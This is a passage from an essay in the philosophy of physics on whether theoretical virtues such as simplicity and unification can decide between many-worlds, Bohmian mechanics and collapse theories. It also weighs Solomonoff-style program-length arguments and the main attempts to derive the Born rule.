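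Newton's law of gravitation unifies facts about several planets. Suppose a single force towards the sun acts on all of them and varies as some power of the distance. If the power is −2, each planet's farthest point from the sun stays in the same place, while a power of −2.01 would move it by about 1.8 degrees in every orbit. Astronomers found that these points were almost still, so the power is very close to −2. That implies Kepler's rule that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its distance. If each planet had its own force, an astronomer could infer nothing about the other planets' periods from the stillness of one planet's farthest point.

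Some philosophers think this measure is too generous. *Unification and Surprise*, by Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, reports that Marc Lange objected in 2004 that joining two unrelated theories can also count as unifying. Myrvold answered in 2017, in *On the Evidential Import of Unification*, that only informational unification adds to a theory's support when people update on evidence, whether or not it explains anything. In 2018 Thomas Blanchard compared a theory that explains a correlation by a common origin with the claim that the correlation will continue by chance. Both make one measurement informative about the other, so Myrvold's measure treats them alike, but the first seems more credible. Blanchard accepts that updating can't account for this difference, and concludes that a theory offering a real explanation deserves a higher prior probability.

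### When the predictions are the same

The fair coin and Copernicus's theory both gain support by giving the observed data a higher probability than their rivals do. Theories that make the same predictions give the data the same probability, so any preference between them still has to come from the prior. Myrvold notes that versions of the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems with every number filled in both entail the data, so neither gets any credit for unification.

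Ptolemy's system included a rule that kept the small circles in step with the sun, so it links the two periods of Mars as tightly as Copernicus's does and gains the same 4 bits. Myrvold answers that this version should have had a lower prior, because it is a special case of the general earth-centred hypothesis, which allowed the small circles to turn at any speed. In the example, it would have 1/16 of the general hypothesis's prior, which restores the 16 to 1 advantage for Copernicus. An astronomer could still prefer Ptolemy, but only if they thought from the start that a moving earth was much less probable, for instance because of what people then believed about falling bodies.

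Even without a rule that favours simple theories, a theory can be penalised if only one specially chosen version of it matches its rival, because that version gets only a share of the theory's prior probability. Bohmian mechanics may face this penalty, because it yields the Born rule only if the particles start in quantum equilibrium, and they could have started in other ways. If Valentini is right that most starting distributions approach equilibrium, the penalty is small. Many-worlds may also face one if it can predict the observed frequencies only with an added postulate. The size of either penalty therefore depends on disputes that physicists have not settled.

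Castellani and colleagues suggest that a unified theory can also gain support from the surprise of finding any unified theory that fits the data. In their example, scientists give a theory a probability of 18 per cent on learning that it is unified. If they also think there was only a 10 per cent chance that a unified theory would fit unless the truth itself was unified, the probability rises to 66 per cent. But Castellani and colleagues count theories that agree about all the data in a domain as one theory, so such a surprise could raise the probability that either many-worlds or Bohmian mechanics is true without favouring one over the other.

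### What could justify the prior

The easiest way to favour simple theories is to give them higher priors, as the 2⁻ᴸ formula does. Kelly objects that a person could "explain" any prejudice this way. He also rejects the argument that we should believe simple theories because they are easier to test and explain more. If the truth is complicated, it lacks those advantages, so the argument is wishful thinking. Someone who follows Occam's razor chooses the simple theory whatever the truth is, so Kelly says that learning the truth from it would be like learning the temperature from a thermometer with no mercury.

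Sober thinks that no general justification exists for preferring simpler theories. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on his book *Ockham's Razors*, he holds that simplicity matters only when it serves some other standard, and that each argument from simplicity relies on assumptions about the case at hand. Suppose two students hand in identical essays. The hypothesis that they copied from one source is simpler than the hypothesis that each wrote alone, and it makes the match far more probable. But if the teacher had asked them to write out a poem from memory, the match would be very little evidence of copying. The simpler hypothesis is better supported in the first case because of facts about how people write essays. Nobody knows comparable facts about how often universes contain hidden particles, so this approach doesn't help us choose between many-worlds and Bohmian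 mechanics.

Kelly argues that people who prefer simple theories will reach the truth with the fewest changes of mind. He does not claim that the truth is probably simple. Suppose a physicist wants to know how many kinds of particle a source emits, and every kind will eventually appear. A physicist who always believes in just the kinds seen so far changes their mind only when a new kind appears. Another physicist has seen two kinds but concludes that there are three. If no third kind appears, this physicist must eventually switch to two, or they will never reach the truth if there are only two. A third kind might then appear and force them to switch back to three.

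This argument is attractive because it explains how a fixed preference for simplicity can help people who don't know whether the truth is simple. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and a friend of Kelly's, praises it in *Occam's Razor*, a notebook page begun in 2016, though he finds some of the definitions behind the theorems unconvincing. But it works only if observations will eventually reveal the complications. No observation will ever force someone who believes in Bohmian mechanics with quantum equilibrium to switch to many-worlds, or the reverse. Both could keep their opinions forever, even though one of them would be wrong.

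Alai (2019), in *The Underdetermination of Theories and Scientific Realism*, defends the stronger claim that virtues are evidence of truth. Scientists rarely take seriously the countless odd theories that would fit their data, and he thinks this is because they assume that nature is orderly. Everyone who generalises from observed cases to new ones makes a similar assumption, and Alai argues that the predictive success of science shows that it is largely correct. The argument is serious because hardly anyone is willing to give up generalising. Shalizi, by contrast, says that the idea that simpler theories are more likely to be true seems "flat-out contradicted by experience".

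Even if Alai is right about the record, in every success the favoured theory made a prediction that could have failed. The coin and Mars examples show why simple and unified theories can do well in those cases, but that explanation doesn't apply when the theories make identical predictions. A realist can answer that people trust a reliable witness about things they can't check, and that nearly everyone believes the spaceship beyond the horizon still exists. This gives some reason to lean towards the simpler of two equivalent theories, but not odds like 1024 to 1. Alai thinks that the virtues do not yet settle the dispute over quantum mechanics, because none of the rivals has enough of them.

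Tulodziecki thinks this debate is about the wrong question. She argues that a list of virtues that indicate truth would rarely settle a real controversy, because serious rivals all have virtues. On her "Epistemic Labour View", a virtue counts in a theory's favour when scientists use it to work on a problem they are trying to solve, whether or not it makes the theory more likely to be true. For example, the influences between distant particles in Bohmian mechanics led Bell to ask whether every theory that matched quantum mechanics must have them, and the result was his theorem. Bohmian mechanics helped physicists learn something important even if Bohmian particles don't exist. On Tulodziecki's view, virtues sometimes break a tie and sometimes don't, and only the history of each case can show which happened.

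### Copernicus, Tycho and Newton

Thomas Kuhn argued that astronomers at first had no evidence for preferring Copernicus to Ptolemy. Both systems used more than thirty circles and were about equally accurate, so he concluded that the choice "could only be a matter of taste". Myrvold's calculation suggests that Kuhn was wrong, since the link between the periods of Mars was a reason to favour Copernicus. Galileo later ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement by observing that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon's.

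The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed another rival, in which the other planets circle the sun and the sun circles a stationary earth. The bodies move relative to one another just as they do in Copernicus's system, so Tycho's explains the periods of Mars and the phases of Venus equally well. Myrvold's measure therefore doesn't favour either system.

According to Alai, the sun-centred system won when it became clear that no other was compatible with Newton's mechanics, in which a body as heavy as the sun can't swing around one as light as the earth. Direct evidence of the earth's motion followed. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered the aberration of light, a slight shift in the stars' apparent positions during the year as the earth's direction of motion changes. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured parallax, the apparent shift of a nearby star against more distant ones as the earth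 moves around the sun.

Coherence with the rest of physics had by then convinced most astronomers that the earth moves, and later evidence supported this view. This coherence was more than elegance, because Newton's mechanics had passed many tests of its own, and anyone who kept the earth still had to reject it or add unknown forces. Alai notes that a determined astronomer could still build an earth-centred system to match even the observations of spacecraft, though everybody would consider this futile.

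### Particles and waves of light

The dispute over light fits Tulodziecki's description, because both sides had virtues. Newton's particles fitted naturally with his mechanics, while the wave theory explained refraction and interference by one mechanism. New evidence broke the tie. In 1818 the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who favoured particles, worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied a bright spot in a round object's shadow. He considered this absurd, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. This strongly supported the wave theory because the prediction had been risky.

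The classical wave theory did not survive intact. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light consists of quanta, now called photons, which that theory can't accommodate. As Duhem had warned, refuting one of two theories did not prove the other.

### Lorentz's ether

Lorentz's ether is the closest historical parallel to the quantum case. Lorentz held that light is a disturbance in an ether at rest, and that bodies moving through the ether contract by just enough to hide their motion. Marchildon's *Bohmian trajectories and the ether* explains that Lorentz used a different time coordinate, "local time", for moving laboratories, but considered it a mathematical aid. Einstein treated it as the time that moving clocks show. Many people now regard both accounts as consistent and in agreement with experiment, but most physicists adopted Einstein's within a decade. Marchildon attributes their choice partly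 to the simplicity of Einstein's account and to the freedom to calculate in any frame.

Simplicity was not the only reason physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory to Lorentz's. Alai, drawing on work by Acuña and the philosopher Dennis Dieks, reports that physicists abandoned Lorentz's theory around 1911 because it was incompatible with the new quantum theory. Brown and Timpson (2005), in *Why special relativity should not be a template for a fundamental reformulation*, add that Einstein designed his theory to avoid such a conflict. Lorentz had started from James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, and Einstein's work on photons had shown that these could not be exactly true. Einstein started instead from two general principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion, and the speed of light does not depend on its source. The two theories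 were also not fully equivalent at first. Lorentz and Joseph Larmor had found that moving clocks slow down in special cases, but Einstein was the first to predict it for every clock.

Special relativity also gained support later from general relativity, which is itself supported by Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight. But no experiment has refuted a version of Lorentz's theory adjusted to match Einstein's predictions exactly. Physicists rejected that version because its ether served no purpose, and most philosophers think they were right. Since no observation could have shown that they were wrong, though, the case isn't evidence that choosing the simpler theory leads to the truth.

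### Is Bohmian mechanics another ether theory?

The philosopher Jeffrey Bub thinks that physicists should treat Bohmian mechanics as they treated the ether. In *Quantum Mechanics is About Quantum Information*, Bub relies on a theorem that he proved with Rob Clifton and Hans Halvorson. It shows that, within a broad mathematical class of theories, the characteristic features of quantum mechanics follow from three limits on what people can do with information:

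- Nobody can send information faster than light by measuring one of two separate systems.
- Nobody can perfectly copy the information in an unknown state for others to use.
- No method of "bit commitment" is completely secure. In bit commitment, one person fixes a choice of 0 or 1 that the other can't yet read and that the first can no longer change.

Bub compares these limits to Einstein's two principles. He argues that any theory that obeys the limits makes no testable predictions beyond those of quantum mechanics, so Bohm's particles are as irrelevant to explaining quantum phenomena as the ether is to explaining electromagnetic ones. He proposes that physicists accept information as a basic ingredient of physics, as they accepted the electromagnetic field.

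Marchildon replies that when physicists dropped the ether, its role of carrying light passed to the electromagnetic field, which has energy and momentum and can exist without matter. Information can't take over the particles' role in this way, because it always has to be information in some physical thing, and tables are not made of it. Marchildon imagines a world in which quantum mechanics predicts the clicks of detectors but has nothing to do with what matter consists of. People there could drop the particles as easily as the ether. In the real world, physicists also use quantum mechanics to explain what detectors are made of, so if the particles are dropped, some other account has to explain this. Many-worlds offers such an account, so this reply defends interpretations in general more than it defends Bohm's.

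Brown and Timpson question whether Einstein's method in special relativity is a good model for explaining quantum mechanics. Einstein compared special relativity to thermodynamics, which starts from the principle that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine and doesn't explain why. He wanted a theory of what rods and clocks are made of, and turned to general principles because he had despaired of finding one. In a 1908 letter he called relativity only "half" a salvation. If he was right, physicists who derived quantum mechanics from principles about information would still need to find its deeper explanation.

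Laudisa (2022), in *The Information-Theoretic View of Quantum Mechanics and the Measurement Problem(s)*, argues that having no extra predictions is too crude a test. He says Lorentz's theory made the ether undetectable to preserve it, whereas the particles in Bohmian mechanics make up matter, and the theory itself explains why their exact positions are inaccessible. The difference is real, but the preferred frame in Bohmian mechanics still closely resembles the ether. Bub and his colleague Itamar Pitowsky also compared GRW to Lorentz's theory, but that comparison is weaker because an experiment could favour GRW over ordinary quantum mechanics.

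The history of thermodynamics also counts against a general rule that physicists should drop whatever adds no predictions. Amit Hagar and Meir Hemmo point out in *Explaining the unobserved* that Bub himself discusses the step from thermodynamics to a theory of molecules, which added something unobserved, unlike the removal of the ether. In the 1890s the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to do without atoms and explain everything by energy. Atoms later led to successful new predictions about the jittering of tiny grains. Bub can reply that Bohm's particles will never lead to new predictions as long as the three limits hold exactly. Valentini denies that the limits must hold exactly, since particles outside quantum equilibrium could carry signals faster than light.

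## Whether many-worlds is the shorter theory

A physicist who accepts the formula 2⁻ᴸ, which favours theories with shorter programs, will give many-worlds a higher prior probability than its rivals only if its program is shorter than theirs. Yudkowsky thinks it must be, because many-worlds needs no collapse rule. His argument compares descriptions of the world, whereas Solomonoff's method, from which the formula comes, compares programs that output an observer's data. The two comparisons can give different answers.

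### A program that contains every notebook

Suppose a physicist measures a hundred silver atoms in the state 0.8 (up) + 0.6 (down) and writes U or D in a notebook for each one. Solomonoff's method counts a program only if its output begins with the string in that notebook. A program that just solves the Schrödinger equation doesn't qualify, because it computes a wave function in which all 2¹⁰⁰ possible notebooks appear. In online discussions of Yudkowsky's essays, commenters objected that somebody still has to pick the right branch, and that supporters of many-worlds do this by hand without including it in the theory's length.

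Accepting data from anywhere in the output would not help. If Tegmark's short program for counting through the whole numbers printed them in binary, its output would include every notebook anyone will ever write. By that standard it would beat every theory in physics, even though nobody could use it to predict anything.

Other commenters replied that a collapse program has the same gap. Its law gives each atom a 64 per cent chance of going up but doesn't determine which atoms went up, so the program needs the random outcomes as extra input. Counting the bits shows that they are right.

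### Ninety-four bits

Recording a result that had probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. An up therefore takes log₂(1/0.64), or 0.644 bits, and a down takes log₂(1/0.36), or 1.474 bits. The average is 0.64 × 0.644 + 0.36 × 1.474 = 0.943 bits per atom, so a notebook with 64 ups and 36 downs takes about 94 bits.

An up can count as 0.644 bits, even though every program is a whole number of bits long, because Solomonoff's method adds up the weights of all the programs that give the same output. Suppose that 16 of 25 equally long instructions produce an up and 9 produce a down. Naming one instruction takes log₂ 25, or 4.644 bits. The 16 instructions for an up together have 16 times the weight of one, which lowers this by 4 bits, to 0.644. The 9 instructions for a down reduce the 4.644 bits by 3.170, to 1.474.

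In GRW, the instructions describe where the random localisations happen. In Bohmian mechanics, they describe starting positions. In Norsen's model, an atom goes up if it starts in the top 64 per cent of its packet, so the program has to specify only whether the atom starts in that region. The remaining digits of its position don't affect what the notebook records. In many-worlds, the instructions identify a branch. The weight of this physicist's branch is 0.64⁶⁴ × 0.36³⁶, or about 2⁻⁹⁴, so identifying it takes about 94 bits.

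A many-worlds program could omit the weights and count all 2¹⁰⁰ sequences equally, but locating any one of them would then take 100 bits. That is 5.7 bits more than with the weights, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 53 to 1 against equal counting. After a thousand atoms in the same proportions, the ratio would exceed 10¹⁷ to 1. Equal counting is therefore a different theory with different predictions, and experiments have refuted it.

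| Theory | What its program needs besides the Schrödinger equation | What settles the results | Cost of 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRW | Localisation rules, with a rate and a width | Random localisations | 94 bits |
| Bohmian mechanics | Guidance equation and a starting distribution | Starting positions | 94 bits |
| Many-worlds, Born weights | A rule that extracts a branch by its weight | The branch's address | 94 bits |
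| Many-worlds, equal counting | A rule that extracts a branch and ignores its weight | The branch's address | 100 bits |

### The rules that are left

The 94 bits appear in the total for every theory that fits the data, so they cancel. Every program also needs a starting state and some code that turns the physics into Us and Ds. The remaining difference is the length of the collapse rule, the guidance law or the rule for extracting a branch.

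The extraction rule could be quite short. The program could run the Schrödinger equation to the end of the experiment, draw one arrangement of all the particles at random with probability |ψ|², and read the notebook in that arrangement. One draw is enough, because each branch contains its own record of the earlier results. A GRW program is longer, because it has to state the localisation rules and also read the notebook. A Bohmian program makes the same random draw at the start of the experiment instead of the end, and then needs the guidance equation to move the particles. On this rough count many-worlds is the shortest, although its program includes the Born rule and is only one equation shorter than the Bohmian one.

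Under the formula, a small difference in length makes a large difference in probability. If the guidance equation took 30 bits to state, many-worlds would start out about a billion times as probable as Bohmian mechanics. The comparison therefore needs exact lengths, which nobody has. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given output, so writing a program gives only an upper limit on the shortest one's length.

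*Why Many-Worlds Is Not The Rationally Favored Interpretation* argues that the comparison is premature because the interpretations are unfinished and unlike one another, and hardly anybody has tried to express them in a common framework. This objection is too strong for experiments with slow particles, where GRW and Bohmian mechanics have exact equations, but it is fair for anything that involves light, because no Bohmian or collapse program yet exists that outputs the data. The essay also argues that many-worlds adds a hypothesis to quantum mechanics by reading a superposition as several coexisting things, and that amplitudes might instead come from the probabilities of some deeper theory with one world.

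### Another programming language

A program's length also depends on the language. Any program in one language will run in another if an interpreter comes first, so its shortest versions in the two languages differ in length by at most a constant, roughly the length of the interpreter. This constant hardly matters when the data run to millions of bits, but it can easily be hundreds or thousands of bits, and the guidance equation may take fewer. Somebody could design a language in which GRW is the simpler theory, because a single instruction evolves a wave function with GRW localisations while the plain Schrödinger equation takes a page.

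If we reject such a language as contrived, our judgement about which language is natural decides between the theories, which the formula was supposed to do. *Objective and Subjective Solomonoff Probabilities in Quantum Mechanics* (2018) describes the choice of language as a dial. With an extremely simple language, such as the lambda calculus (a minimal notation for functions), counting programs leads to something like many-worlds. Richer languages, which build in a person's background beliefs, lead towards a view like QBism.

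Defenders of Solomonoff's method usually answer that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. It is a theorem that the predictions of two people who start with different languages will almost certainly converge, provided each gives some probability to everything the other considers possible. But if two theories make the same predictions, a 30-bit preference for one of them will still be 30 bits after a million experiments. The reply therefore fails for the theories Yudkowsky is comparing.

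Recent philosophical criticism also attacks the method's use in ordinary prediction. No algorithm can calculate a Solomonoff prior, and defenders usually answer that people can calculate approximations to it. But computable approximations, unlike the exact priors, don't always converge with one another, so a defender who relies on them loses the guarantee of eventual agreement. Even with exact priors, agreement comes only in the long run. After any finite number of green emeralds, the prior based on some language still favours the prediction that the next one will be blue.

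### One output, several worlds

Suppose physicists did agree on a language, and the shortest program turned out to be the one that solves the Schrödinger equation and draws a single arrangement of particles at the end. An Everettian would say that the draw locates the physicist among many real branches. Someone else might believe that only one arrangement exists at any moment, that it jumps at random with probability |ψ|², and that the wave function is just a law governing the jumps. Both would write the same program and predict the same notebook, so the method gives them no reason to agree about what exists.

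Inferring the worlds from the program requires a further principle, such as that whatever the shortest program computes along the way to its predictions is real. The spaceship beyond the horizon makes such a principle attractive, since the easiest way to predict what people on earth will see is to assume that the ship continues to exist. But the principle isn't part of the formula 2⁻ᴸ, and Bohmians who treat the wave function as a law would reject it.

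### Whether the Born rule comes free

The extraction rule draws branches with probability |ψ|². If many-worlds implied that probability, its supporters could say that they had added nothing to the Schrödinger equation. The code would still have to apply the rule, but the rule would no longer be an arbitrary choice. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) finds that every existing derivation of this probability adds assumptions to standard quantum mechanics. It focuses on additivity, the assumption that the probability of a result equals the sum of the probabilities of the finer results that make it up.

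The 64/36 atom shows how this assumption rules out probabilities proportional to the unsquared amplitudes. For amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6, those probabilities would be 57 per cent for up and 43 per cent for down. If the up branch then divides into 16 equal parts and the down branch into 9, each part has an amplitude of 0.2, and the same rule gives 16/25 and 9/25, or 64 and 36 per cent. The probability of up has changed because of a division that nobody need have noticed. With squared amplitudes, the probability of up is 64 per cent before and after the division, since 0.8² and 16 × 0.2² both equal 0.64.

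Andrew Gleason generalised this in 1957 by proving that, under suitable assumptions, squared amplitudes are the only consistent way to assign weights. Randall (2014), in *An Algorithmic Interpretation of Quantum Probability*, judges other derivations of the Born rule unsuccessful or only partly successful, but thinks Gleason's comes as close to a proof as anyone should want. Gleason's theorem does not explain why an Everettian should treat the weights as probabilities of anything.

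*Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* explains why it looks wrong to get the probabilities from Solomonoff's method itself, by making branches with short descriptions more probable. After a million fair quantum coin flips, the chance that the next thousand all land heads is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ according to physics. The simplicity prior makes this vastly more likely, because a program that already contains the flips so far needs only a short addition to output heads from then on. Real quantum flips show no such bias towards simple patterns. The bias is less damaging than the essay suggests, because the program must also specify where the run of heads begins. That takes about 20 bits for a typical position near the millionth flip, so the chance is at most around one in a million and shrinks as the record grows. Still, the prior predicts well only because the Born rule is one of the programs it contains.

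### Deutsch's game

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to derive the Born rule from the behaviour of a rational player who knows the rest of quantum mechanics but has no concept of probability. The player plays games in which a measurement determines the payoff, and the value of a game is the certain payment that the player would find equally good. Deutsch assumes that the player's preferences are consistent, that a fixed bonus raises a game's value by the amount of the bonus, that replacing part of a game with something of equal value leaves the game's value unchanged, and that a game's value to the banker is the negative of its value to the player.

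An atom has equal amplitudes for up and down, and a game worth V pays 10 for up and nothing for down. The banker's side of the game pays −10 for up and nothing for down, and is worth −V. Adding 10 to both of the banker's payoffs gives a game that pays nothing for up and 10 for down, and is worth 10 − V. This is the original game with up and down exchanged. Since the amplitudes are equal, Deutsch takes the two games to have the same value, so V = 10 − V, and V is 5.

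For the amplitudes 0.8 and 0.6, the proof adds a second system with 25 distinguishable states, controlled by the result. If the atom goes up, this system enters an equal superposition of 16 of the states, and if it goes down, of the other 9. The combined state then has 25 parts, each with an amplitude of 0.2. By an extension of the first argument, a gambler should value all the parts equally. Since 16 of them pay 10, the game is worth 160/25, or 6.40, the same as it would be to a gambler who believed in a 64 per cent chance of up. Deutsch called this deriving a "tends to" from a "does", meaning a probabilistic statement from a deterministic one.

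Within months, Barnum, Caves and colleagues replied in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (1999) that the derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. The natural place to look for them is the exchange of up and down. If a measurement has only one result, something besides the amplitudes might favour up. For instance, if every Bohmian atom started at the top of its packet, atoms with equal amplitudes would all go up, and the game would be worth 10.

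In *Everettian Rationality*, Wallace answered that the flaw disappears if one assumes many-worlds from the start. Both results then occur, and the theory contains nothing beyond the branches and their amplitudes that could favour either. This is a good answer to that objection, but it means the argument can't help someone decide between many-worlds and its rivals unless they already consider many-worlds a candidate. *A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) gives a related derivation and claims that it can be defended on any interpretation that accepts its postulates. If so, the Born rule gives many-worlds no special advantage.

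### Why a rational person should care

Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, turned Deutsch's idea into a theorem. The theorem is that a rational person who knows a result has weight p must act as if its probability were p. He points out that ordinary probability has no comparable proof. Standard decision theory shows that a rational person bets according to some set of probabilities, but someone who gives an apparently fair coin a 99 per cent chance of heads breaks none of its principles. Most philosophers postulate that people should match their beliefs to the objective chances. If Everettians can prove the corresponding rule, they have a justification that everybody else lacks.

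Wallace's proof is valid, so the dispute is about its premises. A later version of *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) counts ten assumptions and remarks that Wallace proves only that they imply the Born rule. Four concern which actions are available, two are general principles of rationality, and four apply only to a branching world. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) checks the proof and concludes that the axioms are not so reasonable that every rational person must accept them.

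The main charge of circularity, which *Analysis of Wallace's Proof* traces to a 2007 paper by Baker, concerns decoherence, which Wallace uses to define the branches that people bet on. Decoherence never removes interference completely, but physicists ignore the remaining terms because their amplitudes are so tiny that they make almost no difference to any probability. Someone still trying to show that amplitudes determine probabilities can't use that reason.

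Everettians can reply that physicists neglect small quantities everywhere. *Against Many Worlds* compares this to an astronomer treating a slightly flattened planet as a perfect sphere. Newton's theory predicts what people would observe with either shape, so the astronomer can calculate how little the approximation matters. But in many-worlds, nobody can calculate how little a branch of tiny amplitude matters until somebody connects amplitudes with observations.

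*Against Many Worlds* also asks why anyone should be rational in Wallace's sense. The usual answer is that rational people probably do better. But every possible future occurs in some branch, so some people break all of Wallace's rules and prosper. The paper calls them "Costanza agents", after a television character who succeeds by doing the opposite of what his instincts tell him. An Everettian wants to call such people improbable, but that again assumes the connection between weight and probability.

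Some defenders answer that anyone who ignores the Born rule will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and that this argument doesn't rely on probabilities because the loss is certain. *Against Many Worlds* replies that the loss isn't certain, because in some branches the winner never collects. Defenders could ignore those branches by denying that branches of very low weight are real, but they would then have to specify a cutoff. These objections defeat the claim that the Born rule follows from the Schrödinger equation and bare rationality. However, a person who already accepts that branches of tiny weight hardly matter still has strong reasons to use the Born weights for the rest.

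### Before Alice looks

Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, start from what an observer should believe instead of how she should bet. Suppose Alice has measured an atom but hasn't looked at the device. On their view, the whole world has already branched, and there are two identical Alices who don't know which branch they are in. Each can ask how confident she should be that her device reads "up". Wallace prefers a picture in which Alice doesn't branch until the result affects her. If he is right, this uncertainty need not occur.

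Setting probabilities by counting branches has an odd consequence here. Suppose Alice measures an atom with equal amplitudes for up and down. If the result is up, her colleague Bob's device measures another atom, also with two possible outcomes. If it is down, Bob's device does nothing. After Alice's measurement there are two branches, so she should be 50 per cent confident of up. After Bob's there are three, two of them with up, so she should be 67 per cent confident, although nothing more has happened to her or her device.

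Sebens and Carroll rule this out with a principle that they call epistemic separability: changes purely to the surroundings don't affect the probabilities that someone should assign to a local result. The case with equal amplitudes then follows in a few steps. One detector shows a heart or a diamond, and another shows a club or a spade:

- In case 1, one branch has a heart and a club, and the other has a diamond and a spade.
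- In case 2, somebody has rewired the other detector, so one branch has a heart and a spade, and the other has a diamond and a club.

The rewiring doesn't affect the detector that shows hearts and diamonds, so a heart has the same probability in both cases. If we now treat the other detector as the local one, and the amplitudes are equal, a spade also has the same probability in both cases. In case 2 the heart and the spade are in the same branch, so they are equally probable. The heart branch and the spade branch of case 1 must therefore be equally probable too, at one half each. Dividing unequal branches into equal parts, as Deutsch did, gives probabilities of 64 and 36 per cent for amplitudes of 0.8 and 0.6.

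Sebens and Carroll acknowledge the worry that their derivation of the Born rule is circular, because their account of how separate worlds emerge uses decoherence, and an objector may say that the derivation can't assume decoherence. *Against Many Worlds* objects instead that symmetries justify equal probabilities only when they belong to the process that selects a result. A round dartboard looks the same from every side, but darts may not land evenly on it, because the thrower may favour the upper left. The paper argues that in many-worlds nothing selects Alice's branch, as if there were a dartboard but no thrower.

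This objection seems to ask for too much. Alice doesn't know what her device shows, and she needs some degree of confidence before she looks. But the separability principle is an assumption about what she should believe, and she could reject it without contradicting the Schrödinger equation or any other physics. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) adds that quantum states with equal amplitudes usually don't correspond to outcomes that one could swap in space, so spatial symmetry doesn't provide a general proof either.

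### Taking the rule as a postulate

If no derivation of the Born rule works, an Everettian could try to add the rule as an axiom, but *Against Many Worlds* argues that even this is impossible. Branches are only patterns in the wave function, and the paper compares assigning them probabilities by axiom to deriving tables and chairs from chemistry and then decreeing that they must be yellow.

Baxter (2026), in *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, answers that the wave function already fixes the weight of every record, and the axiom only says that this weight is a probability. What counts as a record is slightly vague, but so is a chair's mass, because no exact fact settles which particles at its surface belong to it, and chairs still have masses. This answer works for a theory stated in words, but a program needs an exact rule. The programmer would have to specify exactly what counts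 as a record, which would add some bits.

Baxter also answers Maudlin's question of what the probability is a probability of. If four players are each dealt one of the four aces, someone is certain to get the ace of spades, but each player has only a 1 in 4 chance of getting it. Similarly, a record of "up" is certain to exist, and the 64 per cent concerns which record a later observer will have. Baxter admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the card players are different people before the deal, whereas the later observers all continue one person. Baxter replies that each later observer is connected to the earlier physicist by the same memories and causes as the single survivor of a collapse would be.

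Postulating the Born probabilities in many-worlds weakens the argument that it is the simpler theory. Baxter defends many-worlds by correctly pointing out that collapse theories postulate them too, but this only makes the two theories equal on this point. Supporters of many-worlds can still argue that it is shorter because it doesn't change the wave function's evolution, but not because it does without a law of probability.

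### Whether frequencies can be evidence

Physicists believe quantum mechanics largely because its probabilities match the frequencies they observe. If many-worlds is true, measuring a hundred atoms produces every possible sequence of results, so the theory predicts that one observer will see 64 ups and another will see 12. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* reports an argument by the philosopher David Albert, who doubted that frequencies could confirm the Born rule because many-worlds includes "maverick" worlds in which the rule's statistics fail.

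*Many Retrocausal Worlds* credits McQueen and Vaidman with the reply that the Born rule also predicts lasting features of the world, such as the blue sky, and that these support the rule without any series of measurements. But the sky is blue because of how a vast number of photons scatter, and in some maverick branches they scatter differently, so the same worry applies.

With Baxter's postulate, frequencies work as evidence in the ordinary way. The physicist has learned that the notebook in hand contains this sequence, not merely that some notebook does. The sequence has a likelihood of about 2⁻⁹⁴ under the Born weights and 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under equal counting, and these numbers enter Bayes' rule just as they would for a collapse theory. Some observers will be misled, but an unlucky run of collapses could also mislead a physicist in a single world.

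*Against Many Worlds* doesn't accept the comparison. In a single world, people can assume that nature is regular, and the assumption might be true. In many-worlds, every possible future follows every possible past, whatever frequencies the physicist has seen. Past results would not support an axiom that places "us" in a well-behaved branch. The axiom also wouldn't explain why one person should learn anything from other people's measurements, if each person is on a separate path through the branches.

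This argument is powerful against an Everettian who has no probability law, but weaker against Baxter, whose law covers every observer's records, past and future, and doesn't place anybody in a chosen branch. The paper's claim that well-behaved branches are rare seems to rely on counting all branches equally, but under the postulate they aren't equally probable.

Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, thinks critics have the order of argument backwards. He argues that if quantum mechanics is correct, objective probabilities are branch weights, and philosophers should revise their ideas about probability to fit a successful theory, as they did with time after relativity. But this success consists largely of matching observed frequencies. A critic who doubts that Everettians can use frequencies as evidence will not accept it as a reason to reinterpret probability unless the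 Everettian first assumes something like Baxter's law.

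## Whether the virtues can be weighed into one ranking

Even if van Fraassen is wrong, and simplicity, coherence and the other virtues make a theory more likely to be true, anyone using them to choose a version of quantum mechanics must combine them, because no version does best on every virtue. Kuhn warned in 1977 that scientists who share his five criteria can still rank theories differently, since they apply and weight the criteria differently.

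### The virtues one by one

The table compares the three main descriptive theories with QBism, on which a wave function expresses one person's expectations.

| | Many-worlds | Bohmian mechanics | Collapse theories | QBism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity of law | Schrödinger equation alone | One extra equation | Extra rules and two new constants | Schrödinger equation, as a guide to belief |
| Economy of ontology | Disputed | Disputed | One world, with or without added matter or flashes | Disputed |
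| Fit with relativity | Good | Poor: needs a preferred frame | Disputed | Good |
| Account of probability | Disputed | Good, given quantum equilibrium | Good: the law contains chances | Good: a person's confidence |
| Definite outcomes | One in each branch | Yes | Disputed | Yes, for the person who acts |
| Reach into field theory | Full | Disputed | Very limited | Full |

Supporters and critics disagree about seven of these cells:

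- Many-worlds, ontology: supporters count one basic ingredient, the wave function, while critics count the branches.
- Many-worlds, probability: critics doubt that branch weights are probabilities of anything, and some supporters have to postulate that they are.
- Bohmian mechanics, ontology: Deutsch counts the empty branches as extra worlds, while Bohmians who treat the wave function as a law count only particles.
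- Bohmian mechanics, field theory: Bricmont says that existing models recover the predictions, and Wallace says that nobody has derived even one.
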